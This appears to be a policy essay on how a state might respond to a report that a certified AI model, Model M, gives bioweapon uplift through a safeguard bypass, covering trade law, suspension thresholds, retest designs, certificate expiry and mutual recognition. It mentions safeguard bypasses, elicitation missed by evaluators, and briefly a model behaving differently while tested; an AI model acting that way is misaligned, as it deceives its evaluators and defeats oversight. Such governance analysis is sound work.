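Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures lets a state act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. State A and State B could copy this rule into their own agreement, where it would fill the gap that Article 15(2) leaves on review. The WTO agreement itself deals with pests, contaminated food and diseases carried by animals, plants and their products, so it almost certainly does not cover a computer service, even one that could help somebody make a pathogen.

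A hosted model looks most like a service supplied across a border, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services governs. State A may have made no commitment to open the relevant sector, in which case a ban might not break any market-access promise. If it has made one, Article XIV still allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as State A does not apply them arbitrarily or as disguised protectionism. State A would struggle to meet that condition if it banned Model M but left a domestic model on sale that gave the same help. The comparison with other models that its institute makes when checking the report is therefore also useful as legal evidence.

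Governments often prefer to cite national security, because Article XIV *bis* lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The article covers only action related to supplying the military, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the matching clause for goods ruled that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. The United States holds that each state decides for itself. A dangerous model from a friendly country is not obviously an international emergency, so the health exception is probably the safer basis for State A. State A could more usefully cite the security article when it declines to describe the bypass, because the article also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security.

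### Rasser's timetable and graded remedies

None of these laws gives State A a schedule in hours. Rasser proposes one for the United States in his plan for an independent review agency. After receiving a credible report of an acute threat, the agency would conduct a 72-hour emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

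He also wants the agency to have more choices than leaving a model alone or switching it off. His four remedies get stricter as the finding gets more serious. The Model M examples in the last column are invented.

| Finding | Rasser's remedy | How it might look for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | A patch and monitoring | The bypass produces help that several other models also give |
| Moderate uplift | Conditional deployment, narrower access and more logging | The model saves trained biologists time on one stage of the work |
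| A high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix | A bypass unlocks help with a difficult stage that no other model gives |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation across government | Somebody appears to be using that help to make a weapon |

Rasser argues that 72 hours can be enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already held from its review before release. He points out that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers.

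That answer is reasonable for the country that tested the model, but not for State A, which never tested Model M before release and so has no earlier results to compare with. State A could manage a 72-hour review only if the recognition agreement obliged State B to keep its test records and hand them over within hours. Automatic lapse causes a related problem, because if State B or the developer controls access to older versions of the model, that party could let an order expire by responding slowly. State A could deal with this by pausing the order's time limit while an access request is outstanding, with a fixed limit on the pause.

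The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would give private auditors who find an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) warns that these auditors could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them.

Critics similarly object that the agency Rasser proposes would be captured, meaning that it would come to serve the industry or whoever holds political power. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured, since a competitor's private report led to the June 2026 suspension. Besides fixed terms and written findings, he would protect the agency with rules on conflicts of interest, several competing evaluators, public funding instead of industry fees, and a law that expires unless Congress renews it.

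His reply shows that the present arrangement is bad, but it does not establish his stronger claim that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture. An improvised decision can be influenced only once, whereas a captured agency could make biased decisions for years and give them the authority of a formal finding. His safeguards do reduce that risk, and public funding directly answers Sexton's worry. Competition among evaluators helps only if the agency picks the evaluator, because developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one. State A would also face pressure from domestic companies that compete with Model M, which is a good reason to publish which remedy it chose and why a milder one would not be enough.

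### Whether to act before the check is finished

State A's institute may need several days to confirm the report, and State A must decide whether to suspend Model M in the meantime. A simple calculation helps, although its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose suspending Model M causes 1 unit of loss a day in work and business. If the report is right, leaving the model available causes 10 units of expected harm a day. Checking the report takes three days. Suspending the model during the check causes 3 units of loss whether or not the report is right. Waiting causes 30 units of expected harm if the report is right and none if it is wrong. If the probability that the report is right is *p*, the average harm from waiting is 30*p*. Suspension therefore does less damage on average when 30*p* is greater than 3, that is, when *p* is above 10 per cent.

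The threshold is the daily loss from suspension divided by the daily loss from a true danger, because the length of the check cancels out. It changes a lot when those losses change.

| Daily cost of suspension | True danger costs 5 a day | True danger costs 10 a day | True danger costs 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 6% |

State A will not know which row or column it is in. If it can put rough probabilities on the losses, it should divide the average loss from suspension by the average loss from a true danger. The average can be very different from the most likely figure. Suppose suspension causes a loss of 1 unit a day, and a true danger has a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 2 units a day and a 10 per cent chance of causing one of 1,000. The most likely figure for the danger gives a threshold of 50 per cent, but the average,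 101.8, gives about 1 per cent.

This is the best argument for acting early on biological weapons, but it is easy to abuse, because an official who estimates the harm of a catastrophe to be large enough can justify suspending any model on a rumour. The estimate should therefore include only the extra harm that three more days of access would cause. That harm may be small if Model M has been public for months and nobody else knows of the bypass, but it rises sharply if news of the bypass has leaked.

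The simple version also assumes that State A lifts the suspension as soon as the check clears the model. Governments are often slower. Suppose a suspension lasts 18 days once it begins, as the June suspension did, even if the report proves false on day three. Suppose also that a real fault would take until day 18 to repair, whether State A suspends the model now or after the check. Suspending now causes a loss of 18 units whether or not the report is right. Waiting causes no loss if the report is wrong, but if it is right, waiting causes 30 units of harm and then a loss of 15 units over the remaining days of suspension, for a total of 45. The threshold becomes 18 divided by 45, or 40 per cent. Early action is therefore much easier to justify if the order expires unless the institute confirms the report.

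One-off losses also raise the threshold. Switching a model off interrupts work already under way and may offend State B, however short the suspension. If this one-off loss is 3 units, on top of the daily loss from the suspension, the threshold for a three-day check doubles to 20 per cent. For a one-day check it reaches 40 per cent, because the one-off loss is the same but there is less harm to prevent. If the institute can finish by tomorrow, State A may do better to wait unless the possible harm is very large.

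A milder measure is often better than either doing nothing or full suspension. If limiting Model M to approved users causes a loss of 0.3 units a day and prevents 80 per cent of the harm, the average daily loss is 0.3 plus 2*p*, compared with 10*p* for doing nothing and 1 for full suspension. Controlled access therefore has the lowest average loss when the report has between about a 4 and a 35 per cent chance of being right. A first report from a competent institute could easily fall in that range, which supports Rasser's case for having intermediate remedies ready.

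### When the weights are public

All of this depends on the restriction working. Once Model M's weights are public, an order to the developer will not delete copies people already have, and anyone with the skills and equipment can remove the model's refusals.

If a suspension prevents only 20 per cent of the harm, State A saves 2 units a day instead of 10 when the report is right, and the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If it prevents only 5 per cent, State A saves 0.5 units a day at most, which is less than the 1 unit a day it loses by suspending, so suspension is not worthwhile even if the report is certainly true.

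A restriction can still help. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company even when the weights are open. State A can order hosting companies in its territory to stop offering Model M or to put filters on it. It can ask the main download sites to remove the weights, which will reduce casual copying but will not stop a determined person. It can also bar companies from building Model M into new products, and press the developer not to publish a more capable successor. These measures mostly affect people with little skill or money, and would do little to hinder a well-equipped group that already has the weights.

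Developers who publish a model's weights are still subject to the law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk. But a legal power to order a recall has little effect if nobody can carry it out. The European Union acknowledged this limit in its July amendment, in a passage about AI-generated sexual images. It said that corrective measures must be reasonable given how a company released its system, and gave open-source release as an example.

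If the weights are already on thousands of computers, announcing in a public order that Model M helps with biological weapons also gives the computers' owners a reason to look for that help. It may be better for State A to approach hosting companies and download sites privately first, and to spend more effort on other obstacles to an attack. State A could, for example, require companies that make DNA to order to screen both their customers and the sequences they request.

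State A has the strongest reason to act quickly when the developer hosts Model M today but plans to publish the weights soon. A short delay to publication does little harm, and State A cannot undo publication if the report later proves right. It may have to ask State B to order the delay, because closing its own market would not stop the developer from posting the weights.

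## Finding out why the first assessment missed the uplift

With Model M restricted, State A has to find out why State B's institute missed the uplift before it takes any step against the institute. Even careful testers can miss uplift, so the miss alone doesn't show that the institute tested badly.

### Poor testing, new methods or a changed model

State B's institute may have made testing mistakes that tend to recur, such as trying only one style of prompt, stopping each attempt too early, or recording refusals as a lack of ability.

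Alternatively, nobody may have known how to bring out the uplift at the time of the first assessment. Better prompts, better software tools or more computing power can reveal an ability the model had all along. In that case, every certificate of the same age has the same weakness, including any issued by State A's own institute, and State A has no reason to think State B's testers are worse than its own.

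The developer may also have retrained the model or loosened its safeguards after certification, much as Boeing made the 737 MAX's flight-control software more powerful after analysing its safety. The certificate could then be accurate about the version that State B's institute tested but a poor guide to the one people now use.

A model may also have behaved differently while being tested, as some diesel cars did in emissions laboratories, and the comparison below cannot rule that out.

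### The retest grid

To tell these explanations apart, State A has to vary the model and the test method separately. It can do this with six tests. Testers run both the certified version of Model M and the current one with each of three methods: the one State B's institute originally used, the best one available on the date of the certificate, and the best one available now. "Method" here covers the prompts, tools, any fine-tuning, number of attempts and computing budget.

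The tasks and the scoring must stay the same throughout. NAAIMES advises that evaluators should always score outputs in a comparable way, but may vary prompts and settings to see a model's best performance. It also describes agreeing on the approach before collecting any data (preregistration) as best practice. Both institutes should therefore settle the tasks, the threshold and the meaning of each pattern before either sees a score.

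Suppose they choose 200 tasks, each based on a point where people trying to make a biological weapon tend to get stuck. They agree that solving 50 per cent of them counts as serious help. All the scores below are invented percentages.

| What the pattern points to | Version of Model M | Original method | Best method at certification | Best method now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New elicitation | Certified | 31 | 34 | 62 |
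| | Current | 33 | 37 | 66 |
| Poor testing | Certified | 31 | 58 | 62 |
| A changed model | Certified | 31 | 34 | 36 |
| | Current | 55 | 59 | 64 |

In the new-elicitation pattern, the certified version crosses the threshold only when tested with today's method. When State B issued the certificate, the best testers in the world would have scored it at about 34. The update made little difference, since the current version scores only two to four points higher than the certified version when both are tested with the same method.

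In the poor-testing pattern, the certified version scores 58 with a method that was available at the time. State B's institute got 31 because it used a weaker method. The table omits the current version's scores because they do not affect this conclusion.

If the model changed, the certified version will score far below the threshold however it is tested, and the current version will score much higher even with the original method. In that case, State B's certificate was correct for the version it covered.

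If the current version scores higher, State A needs to know whether the weights or the safeguards changed. State A can run the certified weights with the current model safeguards, then the current weights with the certified safeguards. A developer that has only loosened a filter can restore the old one within hours, but retraining the weights takes longer.

The scores for the best method available at certification are the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to decide which methods were available then. The two institutes could argue about this for months. State B's institute could help by filing a short note with each certificate that lists the stronger methods it knew about and explains why it did not use them.

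Testers also have to avoid tuning their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score, because they may find prompts that suit those particular tasks, which would make a new method look better than it is. NAAIMES suggests, as a rough guide, keeping 20 to 30 per cent of tasks for the final test and using most of the others for tuning. For a final test of 200 tasks, the institutes would need a pool of about 670 to 1,000. The tasks must also stay secret, because a developer might otherwise train the current version on them by accident. Model M would then appear to have become more dangerous when it had only seen the questions.

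### How much the scores can vary

A score on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in either direction at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200). This gives 6.9 points for a score of 50 per cent and 6.4 points for 31 per cent.

The score of 58 in the poor-testing pattern therefore has a range of about 51 to 65, which is only just above the threshold. The range for the score of 55 in the changed-model pattern starts at 48, below the threshold. State A could still conclude that the model had changed, because 55 is 24 points above 31, but it could not be sure that the original method would have put the current version above the threshold.

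Small gaps, such as the one between 31 and 34, mean very little. If the two scores came from different sets of tasks, the margin of error on the gap would be about 9 points. Because they come from the same tasks, State A can narrow this by counting the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the better method solved 10 tasks that the original failed, and failed 4 that the original solved. The gain is 3 points with a margin of error of about 3.6, so it could still be chance.

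These margins cover only the choice of tasks, not the variation between runs. NAAIMES notes that this variation persists even with the randomness setting at zero, so testers should run each task several times in every part of the grid.

Some results will not show how much of the rise came from the developer's update. Suppose the certified version scores 31, 48 and 57 with the three methods, and the current version scores 36, 56 and 74. The total rise, from the certified version tested with the original method to the current version tested with today's, is 43 points. The update adds 5 points with the original method and 17 with today's. Both figures are correct, because the updated model makes better use of the new method, so State A cannot attribute a fixed share of the rise to the update.

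The result of 48 is harder to interpret. Its range runs from about 41 to 55, so State A cannot tell whether the best method at certification would have put the certified version over the threshold. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks, and few institutes could write that many good ones about biological weapons. State A should then record the cause as unresolved, though it can still keep the restriction.

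### What the institutes and the developer have to keep

The grid works only if somebody has kept the materials from the first assessment. A recognition agreement would have to require this from the start, because nobody can recreate a deleted model.

| Record | What State A cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The certified weights | Run any new test on the certified version |
| The model safeguards, including filters, standing instructions and any second model that takes over blocked requests | Tell a change in the safeguards from a change in the weights |
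| The tasks, the marking rules and the exact version of any AI judge | Compare old scores with new ones |
| The prompts, tools and settings, including who hosted the model | Repeat the original method |
| The computing budget and the number of attempts | Tell a weak model from a short test |
| The full logs | Re-mark the old answers and see why attempts failed |

State A should start with the logs, because reading them takes little effort and needs no access to the model. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep the model's inputs and outputs and a record of how any AI judge marked them. A specialist may find correct answers that the judge marked wrong. The logs may also contain many refusals. Model M's score of 31 per cent means that it failed 138 of the 200 tasks. If 60 of those failures were refusals, the model might have scored as high as 61 per cent had the testers got past them. State A would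 then have good evidence of poor testing before running any new tests.

The weights are harder to keep safely because they are valuable to the developer and, if the uplift is real, dangerous in the wrong hands. The developer could store them and promise to keep the certified version working until the certificate expires. State B's institute would keep a digital fingerprint of the file, so the developer could not substitute another version undetected. This seems safer than sending copies to every recognising state, though it leaves State A dependent on the developer's cooperation.

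If the certified weights are no longer available, State A can still learn something by running the original method on the current version. A score near the recorded 31 suggests that the update changed little. A score of 55 suggests that the model changed, provided the testers have reproduced the old method accurately. Neither result shows whether the best method available at certification would have caught the problem. An advantage of public weights is that the certified version will always be available for testing.

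*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's ISED on behalf of the country's AI safety institute, argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust a result. For weapons tests, evaluators would have to give much of this information to State A privately.

### How much elicitation changes a score

The best recent measurements of elicitation come from cybersecurity, and they mostly concern the computing budget. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, an AI agent can process during a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when the institute and the security company Irregular raised those limits, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

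AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach 50 per cent at around 650 million tokens, though nobody has shown that the trend would continue that far. A certificate stating that a model scores below 50 per cent means little unless it also states the token budget.

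*More compute, more capability*, a later AISI study, measured how long a task models could handle, based on the time a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million tokens, this rose to about 14 hours. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens could finish a particular simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may well matter most for a weapon.

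Other work found much the same. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one on a company network and one on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the budget and did not level off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, combining larger budgets with repeated attempts and condensing earlier work so that a model could keep going for longer. Newer models gained more at large budgets, so an update and a new method can reinforce each other, as in the mixed pattern above.

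If performance never levels off, "the best method now" has no limit, and a tester with enough time and money might eventually push many models over a threshold. State A and State B should therefore fix a budget for each method, preferably one that a plausible attacker could afford.

State A should be careful about applying these figures to biology. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A larger budget may therefore reveal a good deal about Model M's ability to analyse genetic data, but much less about whether its laboratory advice would work.

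### How much changes after release alter a model

Public measurements of how updates change dangerous-capability scores are much scarcer. The clearest recent example concerns model safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August it narrowed those filters, which reduced the number of redirected biology requests by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

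That was a large change to a model that, by Anthropic's assessment, could give significant uplift to somebody making a biological weapon. The change did not necessarily make Fable 5 more dangerous. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests. It also says the filter now blocks far fewer everyday health and educational questions, and that healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. But a certificate issued in June would have described a system that blocked far more than the one people were using in August. Anthropic had also strengthened the cybersecurity filter before the July relaunch, so it had tightened some safeguards and loosened others within two months of release.

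When the filter blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, the less capable model, so an update to Opus 5 could also change the help available through Fable 5, even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

Retraining can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. AISI found that newer models did better overall than their predecessors but worse on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. An update to Model M could leave its average score unchanged while making it much better at one dangerous step. State A should therefore compare the two versions' scores on each task as well as their averages.

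### What a competent assessor should have found

A pattern that points to poor testing shows that a better method existed. To find State B's institute at fault, State A also has to show that a competent assessor would have used that method, given the time, money and access available and what was known on the date of the assessment.

Whether an institute was negligent to test with a small budget depends on when it ran the tests, and the answer can change within months. AISI says that until November 2025 extra budget rarely changed results on cyber tasks, because models soon got stuck. In March 2026 it published its evidence that this had changed. It would be unfair to call an institute negligent for using a small budget in the summer of 2025, when that was normal practice, but an institute that did the same in June 2026 would need a good reason. For tests run between those dates, the judgement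 depends on what the institute had seen in its own tests.

Cost would explain little of the failure. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $10,000. Staff time and early access to the model are probably scarcer than money. In advice summarised by AISI, the French institute tells evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change a decision, start with quick tests and state their limitations clearly. A small institute might follow this advice and still miss the uplift without being at fault, but its certificate should not have sounded more certain than its testing justified.

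No published standard settles the question. NAAIMES completed its guide only in July 2026, so State A could not fairly use it to judge an earlier certificate. The guide also does not specify which work an evaluator should prioritise when resources are short. In an early account of its approach, AISI described model evaluation as a new and rapidly evolving science.

State B's institute will also object that State A is judging it with hindsight. The objection has some force. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The retest has a similar bias, because its testers already know that Model M can help with a biological weapon, and perhaps at which stage, while the original testers had to search everywhere. Even if the retesters use only old methods, they will know where to apply them, so their score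 of 58 may be higher than anyone would have got at the time.

State A can test the objection by giving the certified version to several outside teams that have not heard about the uplift, along with the methods, budget and number of days that State B's institute had. Mixing Model M with two or three other models would stop the teams from guessing which one matters. If four out of five teams put Model M over the threshold, State B's institute would struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable. If only one does, the institute was probably unlucky. Finding enough cleared specialists who have not heard the news would be difficult, so State A should recruit them before it announces any details.

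### The Infineon chip flaw

A flaw in security chips shows how hard it can be to judge an assessor fairly. The German manufacturer Infineon makes chips that protect secret keys in devices such as passports, computers and login tokens. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a report from the French security company NinjaLab, described a way to extract a key from them. The time the chip's software took to do one calculation varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker who could open the device and hold a probe above the chip for a few minutes could record these differences, work out the key and clone the device.

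The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In that time the chips and the affected software had passed about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products. All were at the highest or second-highest of five levels of resistance to attack.

At first glance, this looks like poor testing on a large scale. Cryptographers know that a calculation on a secret should take the same time whatever the secret is, and Roche was surprised that this one did not. He estimated that his basic equipment cost about €10,000, although he used a more expensive oscilloscope for part of the work. The laboratories could read the source code, but he could not.

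But the timing difference was much easier to find than to exploit. Infineon had disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, and Roche believed that nobody had previously shown this kind of attack on the algorithm. A 2020 paper had said that, as far as was known, specialists considered the algorithm safe. Roche did most of the initial analysis in early 2022. His first version of the attack failed, and he closed the project in the summer of 2023. He returned to it in 2024 and succeeded that March. An expert needed two years, with long breaks, to make the attack work, so a laboratory could reasonably have missed it during an ordinary evaluation.

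The laboratories may have less excuse over the timing difference itself, which a competent assessor could have noticed and either asked Infineon to remove or recorded as a possible weakness. The same distinction would help with Model M. State B's institute may have been unable to know that the model would reach 62 per cent. But if the score was still climbing when the budget ran out, the institute's own data contained a warning sign. AISI says that a score from such a test is only a lower bound. Reporting it as the model's full ability would be a fault even if nobody at the time could have found the true figure.

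The number of evaluations is also less damning than it sounds, because 80 evaluations of related products do not amount to 80 independent searches for a flaw. Laboratories often reuse earlier work when they re-evaluate a product. The German Federal Office for Information Security's report on one Infineon chip (BSI, 2025) states that its evaluation reused specific results from the previous year's. State B's institute could make the same mistake if it certified each new version of Model M by checking only what had changed.

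### What the German certifier did

Roche told BSI, Infineon and others about the flaw on 19 April 2024 and published it on 3 September, after Infineon had developed a fix. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI then issued three new certificates for security chips repaired with updated software, and that it notified others through the disclosure process run by SOG-IS, a group of European states that recognise one another's security certificates. One of the new certificates, BSI (2024), is dated 2 October. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI also said that German identity documents did not use the affected combination of chip and software.

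*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a conference talk given the following March, listed nine recent certificates for products that still included the vulnerable software, eight from BSI and one from the Dutch scheme. BSI certified one of those chips again in July 2025. Its report covers three software versions that Roche lists as affected and one that he lists as fixed.

This may be less careless than it looks. BSI's report says that no attack succeeded in testing if users apply all the measures the developer requires. The evaluation also focused partly on changes to the user guidance, so the new instructions may steer customers away from the vulnerable calculation. But a customer who saw only the word "certified" could easily miss that the result depends on applying those measures. If State B reissues a certificate for Model M that depends on a particular filter or setting, it should state that condition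 on the certificate itself.

As far as the public record shows, BSI did not find any laboratory at fault. It continued to accept Infineon evaluations from TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory named on both the October 2024 and July 2025 certificates. That seems reasonable given how difficult the attack was. BSI's position would have been more convincing with a published explanation of why the evaluations had missed the timing difference and what laboratories would now do about similar ones. State A will want such an explanation from State B even if it accepts that nobody was to blame.

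### The state-of-the-art defence

Product liability law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a manufacturer normally has to pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took care. But it can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development-risks defence.

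In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not common practice in the industry. The court's adviser said, for example, that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

Accessibility matters a great deal in weapons testing because evaluators and developers keep many of their best methods secret. State B's institute could not have used a method for eliciting the uplift that another developer had found and kept private, but it could have used one that an allied institute had shared with State B in confidence. State A therefore needs to know which methods State B's institute had received, as well as which had been published.

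An English court took a stricter view in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The judge held that the blood authorities could not use the defence once they knew that some donations carried the virus, even though they had no test to identify which ones.

On that reasoning State B's institute would always lose, because every evaluator knows that elicitation can miss something. The rule makes sense when a court decides whether an injured patient or a blood authority should bear a loss, but it is much too harsh for judging whether an institute is competent. The 1997 test fits better, though it may still be too demanding, because it would fault an institute for missing a paper published the day before it issued the certificate. State A and State B could agree to count only methods that State B's institute had received or could have read at least three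 months before it issued the certificate.

The EU has since updated the law with a directive that explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also extends the period relevant to the defence, so a manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale or at any time while it remained under the manufacturer's control. For a hosted model that receives updates, that control could last as long as the service does. The directive concerns manufacturers, not testing institutes, but the same idea could apply to certification. State B's institute might be blameless for its original finding but at fault for ignoring a new method it learned about six months later.

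### How long a certificate should last

Expiry dates reduce the harm from a certificate that was sound when the institute issued it but has since become outdated. Common Criteria certificates once had no end date. SOG-IS's *Certificate validity* explains that, because attackers' skills improve, buyers and regulators could not easily tell whether a certified product was still suitable. CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021) records that the international body for Common Criteria adopted nearly identical rules.

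Under the SOG-IS policy, a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue, since nobody can predict new attacks. It stays on the official list for five years by default, and the certifier can extend that for another five if the product passes a fresh assessment against current attacks. The industry group Eurosmart (2022) noted that the EU's replacement scheme would keep a five-year maximum, although documents such as passports are usually valid for ten. The new scheme is now operating, and BSI has used it for another Infineon chip (*EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004*, 2026).

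The policy does not overstate what a test can prove, but it leaves users with most of the risk. If a certificate is technically valid only on the day of issue, State A has little to rely on a month later. State B's institute could also excuse itself after any later discovery by saying that it never promised anything about the future. BSI partly addresses this by recommending regular reassessment, for example once a year, when somebody else relies on a certificate. It also requires the certificate's owner to report newly found vulnerabilities immediately, and reserves the right to revoke the certificate.

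A five-year limit would be far too long for Model M. AISI's evidence on computing budgets changed what counted as adequate cyber testing within a few months. A limit of six months to a year seems more realistic, although nobody has measured how quickly elicitation improves for biological weapons. Shorter limits also mean more renewals, which could take up all the time of an institute with 30 staff and leave nobody to test new models.

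State A and State B could keep the time limit fairly long and add events that trigger an earlier retest. A change to the weights should trigger one, and so should any loosening of the safeguards against weapons uplift. A new elicitation method could also trigger one if it raises scores on similar models by more than the margin of error. In that case, State B's institute would rerun a sample of the old tasks with the new method and repeat the full assessment only if the score changed. The developer would have to report changes to the weights or safeguards, because the institute may have no other way of knowing about them.

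## Choosing what to suspend and following the suspension clause

The restriction already deals with Model M. Suspending recognition protects State A from mistakes about other models, which State B's institute may have certified using assessments with the same weaknesses. State A could stop accepting one certificate, one test method, one institute's work, all findings about one kind of weapon, or everything State B certifies. The scope it can justify depends on why the first assessment missed the uplift.

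### Matching the suspension to the cause

| What State A stops accepting | Cause that justifies it | How it would apply to Model M |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate | The developer changed the model after the test | State A treats the current version as uncertified |
| One test method | Better elicitation shows that the old method misses uplift | State A stops relying on findings made with the old method, including its own institute's |
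| One assessment body | The institute repeatedly failed to use methods that a competent tester would have used | State A accepts no new findings from State B's institute |
| One risk category | Every institute in State B tests one kind of weapon badly | State A retests for biological weapons but still accepts findings on cyber weapons |
| The whole partner system | State B cannot or will not supervise and correct its institutes | State A accepts no new findings from State B |

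This order, from narrow to broad, assumes that State B has several institutes. If it has only one, as seems likely for weapons testing, suspending that institute cuts off all of State B's findings, and suspending a risk category becomes the narrower choice. Trade partners have excluded a category before. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand leave out the riskiest class of medical devices until the parties have done enough to build confidence in each other's assessments.

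If the developer changed Model M after the test, State B's institute is not at fault unless it knew of the change and ignored it. If the developer hid the change, State A has reason to re-examine that developer's other models, even if the institute tested them well.

If better elicitation explains the miss, State A's own findings from the same months are just as doubtful, so State A would find it hard to defend suspending only State B's institute. It could instead raise its own test requirement, since laboratories under ordinary trade agreements test goods against the importing state's rules. In their 1998 agreement, the European Community and the United States promised each other 60 days' notice of such changes, or as soon as practicable when safety requires faster action. State A would also have to give State B's institute a fair chance to qualify under the new requirement. Under Article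 16 of the 1998 agreement, a party may suspend its own obligations if the other side adds a test, does not recognise the bodies designated to carry it out, and so shuts out the party's products.

The two states should keep the test method out of the treaty itself. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that many annexes to the EU's recognition agreements were out of date because the parties could amend them only through the procedure for revising a treaty. The EU has since given the annexes to its Australian and New Zealand agreements a lower legal status to make them easier to revise.

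Poor testing needs more investigation, because one bad result does not show how far the fault extends. State A can retest a random sample of the institute's other certificates, using only methods that were available when the institute issued them. Suppose there are 20 other certificates and five are wrong. A sample of five has a 19 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones, while for a sample of ten the chance is less than 2 per cent. If only two are wrong, a sample of five will miss both 55 per cent of the time, so a clean result from a small sample is weak evidence that the institute is sound.

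State A may prefer to retest the most capable models first. That is sensible for safety, but the results would not be representative of the institute's other work.

If State A suspends too little, dangerous models stay in use. Suppose each of those 20 certificates has a 5 per cent chance of hiding serious uplift, independently of the others. If State A acts only on Model M, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one more dangerous model remains available. If it suspends all 20, it removes, on average, 19 safe models along with one dangerous one. Its own institute would then have to test them all, and at two weeks each, one at a time, the last would return after 40 weeks. State A could do better by starting with the certificates most likely to be affected by the weakness, such as those for models whose scores were just below the threshold or were still climbing when the computing budget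 ran out.

To reject State B's whole system, State A would need evidence about the government. For example, it could show that officials knew the testing was weak and kept accepting the results, or that a minister overruled the testers.

### Suspending an assessment body under Article 8

Article 8 of the EU–US agreement lets one party suspend an assessment body in 20 days, even if the other party objects. The party first gives written notice that it contests the body's technical competence or compliance and intends to suspend it. It must justify this "in an objective and reasoned manner". The other party has to tell the body promptly and give it a chance to refute the criticism or correct the fault.

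Both sides then discuss the matter in the joint committee for that sector. If they have not resolved it within 10 days of the notice, it goes to the main joint committee, which has another 10 days. If that committee reaches no decision, the contesting party can have the body suspended by requesting it. If the sector has no committee, the matter goes straight to the main joint committee, so the process could take about 10 days.

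The joint committee decides unanimously, with one vote for each party. A unanimity rule usually favours the party that wants no change, but under Article 8 a deadlock leads to suspension, so State B could delay State A by 20 days at most.

As a compromise, the committee could decide to verify the body's competence, but the agreement does not specify whether that decision would stop the countdown to automatic suspension. If it would, State A could lose its right to an automatic suspension by voting for verification. State A should therefore agree to verification only if State B accepts a suspension in the meantime. The party where the body is located also normally does the verification, so State B would be checking its own government's institute. The agreement allows joint verification "in justified cases", and this would surely be one.

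Article 8 concerns the body's competence and compliance, so State A also needs more evidence than a missed hazard. It has a reasoned case if the retest grid shows that State B's institute used a poor method when a better one was available. If the grid instead points to new elicitation, State A has no honest ground for contesting the institute, even though the institute's recent findings may be unreliable. Article 8 does not require an outside adjudicator to examine the reasons first, so State A could still force a suspension with a weak case. An AI agreement could remove the temptation to do so by letting either side pause reliance on a test method without accusing anyone of incompetence.

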